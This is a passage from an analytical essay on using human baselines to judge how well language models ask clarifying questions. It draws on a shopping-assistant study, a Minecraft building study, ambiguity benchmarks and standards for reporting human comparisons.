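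The scores that Dai and colleagues quote, 48% for people and 22–32% for models, come from different conditions. The opening statement came in three degrees of vagueness. For a toy excavator, the most abstract was "I need something to keep him busy," and the most concrete described a little kid who loves big construction vehicles and gets bored with quiet toys. People saw only the most concrete statements, for five products. The model scores come from the most abstract statements, across shopping, office work and coding. A fairer comparison uses the same five products and the most concrete statements for both. In that comparison, the median model chose correctly about 25% of the time, and the best model, GLM-5.1, did so 36.9% of the time.

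To check whether the simulated shopper behaved like a real one, the researchers planned for another 75 people, who each named something they had bought on Amazon. One of three models questioned each person, then questioned a simulated shopper who wanted the same product. On average, the models identified the product 40.9% of the time with real people and 42.0% of the time with simulated shoppers. The conversations were about equally long.

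This close match comes partly from differences that cancel out. GPT-5.4 was right 50.0% of the time with people and 36.5% with the simulator. The averages imply that the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B did worse with people, at about 29%, than with the simulator, at about 42%. With 25 people per model, either difference could be chance, but the check can't show that the simulator treats every assistant as people would. The check also covered only shoppers who know what they want and included no human assistants. The simulator's design also matters a great deal. When the researchers switched off the intent evolver, all three models ranked the right product higher relative to the number of turns they took.

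### How firm the human lead is

Dai and colleagues conclude that people outperform all the models they tested. This is true of the overall scores, but results vary widely across the five products. The counts below follow from the reported percentages and standard errors.

| Product | People | Best model | Models ahead of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antacid | 66.7% (8 of 12) | 38.5% | 0 of 14 |
| Wellington boots | 50.0% (6 of 12) | 23.1% | 0 of 14 |
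| Travel mug | 18.2% (2 of 11) | 7.7% | 0 of 14 |
| Dog treats | 66.7% (6 of 9) | 100% | 13 of 14 |
| Toiletry bag | 33.3% (2 of 6) | 69.2% | 4 of 14 |
| All five | 48.0% (24 of 50) | 36.9% | 0 of 14 |

People's lead over GLM-5.1 is 11.1 percentage points. The standard error is 7.1 points for people and 6.0 for the model, so the standard error of the difference is:

√(7.1² + 6.0²) ≈ 9.3

The 95% interval for people's lead over GLM-5.1 runs from about −7 to 29 points, so the two could be equally good. People's lead over the median model is about 23 points, or roughly two and a half standard errors, and is unlikely to be luck. This is evidence that these people beat a typical model, but not that they beat every model.

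Even this interval does not account for the choice of products. People's lead over the best model would be about 21 points without the dog treats and about 2 points without the antacid. Five products are also too few to rank the models reliably. Qwen3.5-35B had the best score for concrete requests on the full set of products (41.7%) but scored only 29.2% on these five.

A second measure seems to contradict the first. The "reward" also gives credit for ranking the right product second or third, and takes off a little for each turn:

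reward = 1.5 × r − 0.02 × T

Here r runs from 0 for last place to 1 for first place, and T is the number of turns. People averaged 0.64, below all 14 models, but the human figures don't fit the formula. Six of the nine people asked about dog treats put the right product first. Even if the other three put it last and everyone used all 15 turns, the group's average would be 1.5 × 6/9 − 0.02 × 15 = 0.70, but the reported average is 0.675. Either the researchers calculated people's reward differently or the table contains an error, so the table doesn't show whether people or models did better.

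All the models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, while people could stop and think, so the result doesn't show what the same models could do with more reasoning. Newer models have since come out, and no published rerun appears to include them.

Other recent tests, which had no human participants, suggest that newer models differ widely in whether they detect the need for clarification. *NFTBench* (2026) tests agents on tasks involving NFTs, which are digital records of ownership. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 11 of the 13 tasks that called for clarification, but ten of the 15 models solved at most three of the ten synthetic tasks of this kind.

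The software around a model matters as well. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models, including GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3, on 48 tasks with missing or ambiguous details. Each model ran in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage what it sees. How often the models asked for clarification varied more between harnesses than between models. A new shopping study that changed both the model and the harness couldn't show which had closed the gap.

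### Better questions or better guesses

If an assistant could see the list and the shopper answered precisely, it could pick one product out of 15 with four yes-no questions, because each could rule out about half of the remaining products. The models couldn't see the list while they asked questions, and the shopper often had no preference yet. People might have done better than models because they asked more useful questions or because they drew better conclusions from the answers.

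The researchers separated these explanations with a replay test, in which each model ranked the products using conversations people had held with the simulated shopper. The median model's accuracy rose from about 25% with its own conversations to 49.5% with the human ones. Eight of the 14 models did better than the people who had asked the questions. Dai and colleagues conclude that the human advantage lies in communication, not inference.

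The design is strong because the same model does the ranking both times and only the conversation changes. The result is also large, unlike the human lead over GLM-5.1. It doesn't show that models are better than people at inference, since 49.5% and 48.0% are practically the same. It would be useful to run the reverse test too, with people ranking the products from the models' conversations. A score of about 25% would confirm that those conversations contained too little information, while a much higher score would mean that people are better at inference.

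The replay also doesn't show what made the human conversations better. People may have asked about more useful features, phrased their questions in ways that got fuller answers, or continued for longer. With the vaguest requests, GPT-5.4 stopped after one or two turns on average, although it was allowed 15. Making every assistant ask the same number of questions would separate the effect of the questions' quality from the effect of deciding when to stop.

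*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) describes a similar separation in a cooperative version of the game Battleship. Models first answered questions that people had asked about the board, and in a later experiment they asked their own. A single score for the whole game would have mixed the ability to answer questions with the ability to ask them.

Training can help too, though unevenly. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on simulated shopping conversations that opened with concrete requests, rewarding it for ranking the right product highly. Its accuracy on new abstract requests rose from 15.2% to 23.6%. But on the five products from the human study, where the requests were concrete, it rose only from 26.6% to 27.5%.

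### When people don't ask

People don't always ask when something is unclear. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) studied 100 conversations between pairs of people building structures in a Minecraft-like world. The architect could see the target structure but couldn't build, and the builder followed the architect's instructions. The researchers gave models each conversation up to a point where a question might help, then compared the models' replies with what the human builder had done.

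The human builders rarely asked about unclear references. When one architect asked for blocks on each side of "the previous one," the builder guessed, chose the wrong block and had to correct the work, whereas a model asked which of two places the architect meant. The human builders asked about none of the sixteen phrases that could refer to more than one thing in the building area, while Llama 3.3 70B asked about five.

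People asked questions about the task itself, such as "what color blocks?", and the models often asked similar questions at the same points. But only people placed blocks and then asked "like that?", or interrupted to check whether a pattern was about to repeat.

The models' higher count for unclear references is weak evidence that they are more careful, because they were prompted to include a question whenever an instruction might be unclear. They were also small or older models, and one person judged which questions were relevant. The difference in the kinds of question is more informative, since being told to ask questions doesn't explain why the models never built something first and then checked it.

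A simple calculation helps explain the builders' behavior. Suppose a guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs L and a question costs c. If the answer settles the matter, asking is worthwhile when:

c < (1 − p) × L

If a guess is right 60% of the time and a mistake wastes ten minutes, guessing wastes four minutes on average, so a one-minute question is worth asking. If a mistake takes only a minute to fix, guessing wastes 24 seconds on average, and the same question isn't worth asking. A builder can usually remove a misplaced block quickly, and the architect will point out the mistake. The shopping assistants couldn't correct a wrong guess, and questions were their only source of information. It is therefore consistent for people to ask useful questions as shopping assistants and very few questions as builders.

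Outside such controlled settings, it is hard to tell when a question was needed. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) makes this point about open conversation, where the possible interpretations are endless and there is no ground truth for when to ask. Human behavior is a useful reference in these cases, but people can also misjudge when to ask, as did the builder who guessed wrong and would have saved time by asking.

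### What a score leaves out

The 48% comes from 50 people in the United States or the United Kingdom who were fluent in English and had passed Prolific's verification for AI studies. Many of them had probably seen prompts and chatbots before. Paid samples can be unusual. In Zheng and colleagues' study of clarifying questions, none of the 180 participants was older than 48, and 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details when they used AI. Neither group represents people in general, and a study of retired people or newcomers to AI might find a different gap, or none.

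A score also combines several abilities. To identify the product, a person had to think of questions, interpret short answers, judge when to stop and compare 15 similar listings, all on a first attempt. Someone could be an excellent judge of what customers want and still score poorly because they lost patience with the list. Tamkin and colleagues refused to call a model superhuman for beating their participants for much the same reason.

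A study that measures only task completion can miss agents' failure to keep to a task's intended restrictions. When Huang and colleagues made the restrictions ambiguous or left them out, the agents' completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that kept to the intended restrictions fell by 73.0 points.

Equal scores can hide different mistakes, as they did when people and models solved riddles. In *NFTBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash also scored equally, each succeeding on 194 of 213 tasks. But Opus solved 11 of the 13 tasks that needed clarification, while DeepSeek solved only six but completed five more of the other tasks. A user who often writes incomplete requests would quickly notice the difference.

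People and models can give the same answer for different reasons. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) compares the kinds of ambiguity that people and models identify in a question. When models correctly called a question ambiguous, they attributed the ambiguity to uncertainty about identity more often than people did, and to uncertainty about scope much less often. A tally of "ambiguous" and "not ambiguous" answers would count these cases as agreement, although the follow-up questions would differ. The models also rarely asked follow-up questions. Even the Claude models, which asked the most, did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions without context.

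### The common reading and the user's own

If 60 of 100 people interpret a task the same way, a model that always follows that interpretation is wrong for the other 40. A human baseline can identify the best single guess about what a stranger means, but a user's earlier messages or files may point to a different interpretation. A model that ignored them to match the baseline would be less useful. Matching the baseline may also make a model less useful to people from a group that the sample left out.

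Asking the user is the obvious remedy, but it can also make users check the result less carefully. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, half of the participants answered two clarifying questions before they saw a recommendation. These participants felt better understood and were more satisfied than the others. They also spent less time checking the recommendation and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it broke one of their stated requirements.

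People were most likely to miss mistakes in the parts of a decision that the questions had covered. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week and was asked whether to install it personally or have someone else do it. A recommendation could follow that preference and still miss the deadline. Researchers therefore can't rely on users' satisfaction or acceptance to judge whether a model interpreted a request correctly. They need to compare the result with what the user asked for.

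The user's own reading of the request can also change during the conversation. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with simulated users who had limited patience and sometimes changed their goals without fully saying so. An agent's question could trigger the change, as when a shop assistant asks about size and the customer reconsiders the whole purchase. Agents that interacted better got better results, but these were still far below what they could achieve with perfect information. A human baseline that uses one opening message measures only how people understand the request at the start.

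### Why human baselines are still useful

In the shopping study, models had a median score of about 25%, while people scored 48% with the same simulator. Models did about as well as people when given the people's conversations, so the information must have been available to anyone who asked for it. Without the human results, readers would have had no way to judge the models' score and could reasonably have blamed the simulator for revealing too little.

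The alternative is to compare models only with each other. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, warn that this can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which each new model looks unremarkable beside a slightly older one while the absolute level of capability keeps rising. Human performance also changes, since people now have years of practice with chatbots, but it is a steadier reference point because it changes much more slowly than the list of leading models.

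Models can also share a mistake that comparing them with each other wouldn't reveal. In the shopping study, they found the right travel mug only once in about 176 attempts. Picking at random from 15 products would have succeeded about 12 times, so something led the models to other mugs. Two of the 11 people found the right one. Eleven people are too few to settle whether the item was faulty or the models shared a bias, but a larger group could settle it.

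People designing an assistant can use the share of people who choose the most common reading as a first estimate of p, the chance that a guess is right. If 97% agree, the assistant can usually go ahead. If the split is 60–40 and a mistake would be serious, it should ask.

A small baseline can still be worth publishing if researchers draw only limited conclusions from it. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) includes a pilot in which ten people chose between possible research directions. They could decline to answer when a question gave too little context, and did so in 12% of their responses. The pilot showed that people could do the task and that their choices varied. The paper makes no direct comparison with the models on its main measures, because each person saw the options in only one order while the models saw both.

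### What a report must disclose

McCaslin and colleagues list what researchers should report about a human baseline. The list includes the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, and anything about the recruitment that could bias the sample. It also includes the scores with a measure of uncertainty, and any important differences between the human test and the AI test. Researchers should also state how much time participants had and used, what resources they could consult, and how the researchers motivated them. All of this belongs in the report itself, even if another team collected the human data. Researchers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of comparison.

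The standard needs some adjustment for ambiguous prompts. It assumes the best baseline usually comes from experts trying to get the highest possible score. That makes sense for laboratory protocols, but a study of ordinary requests needs ordinary readers, and a bonus can change how they interpret the prompt. The report should therefore quote exactly what participants read about pay and scoring.

Current practice falls well short of such a standard. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed 284 papers from language-technology conferences in which people judged longer texts written by models. They checked each paper for 20 details and expected most to report 15 or 16. The median paper reported seven, only five reported more than 13, and none reported all 20.

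| Detail | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Number of texts judged | 85% |
| Number of judges | 77% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Steps to filter out poor data | 6% |
| Statistical measures | 9% |
| Calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

Reporting is probably worse than these figures suggest, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for even a brief mention of a detail. But some details don't apply to every study, and the reviewers agreed on only 81% of yes-no questions in a trial. The papers also had people judge a model's work rather than do the same task, so the figures may not apply exactly to human baselines. Still, in either kind of study, readers can't tell whom a result describes if they don't know where the participants came from.

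For an ambiguous prompt, a report should add several details to the usual ones:

- the full text that people and models saw, including any orienting statements that only one of them received
- the readings that the researchers considered reasonable, and whether they settled on these before seeing the answers
- the number of people who chose each reading, not just the share who were correct
- the number of people who started, quit and failed the checks, for each version of the prompt
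- the model's exact version, reasoning setting, temperature and harness
- the results for each item, so that readers can see whether one product or sentence accounts for the gap

Headline figures for people and models should also come from the same condition. When people's 48% on concrete requests is compared with the models' 22–32% on abstract ones, readers can't tell how much of the gap arises because the abstract requests are vaguer.

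None of this has to take up much space. A report on the hiker prompt, with invented numbers, could cover most of it in a paragraph:

> We recruited 110 adults in the United States through Prolific in May and paid each a flat $1.25. Six quit and four failed both attention checks. The other 100 each saw one prompt, with the letters swapped for half, and could not ask questions. Of these, 61 went by location (95% interval 51–70%), 35 went by whether the sentence mentioned an animal, and four gave another answer. We had decided before collecting the data that both readings were reasonable. The model saw the same text, including the instructions on the survey page, and went by location in 95 of 100 runs at a temperature of 1.
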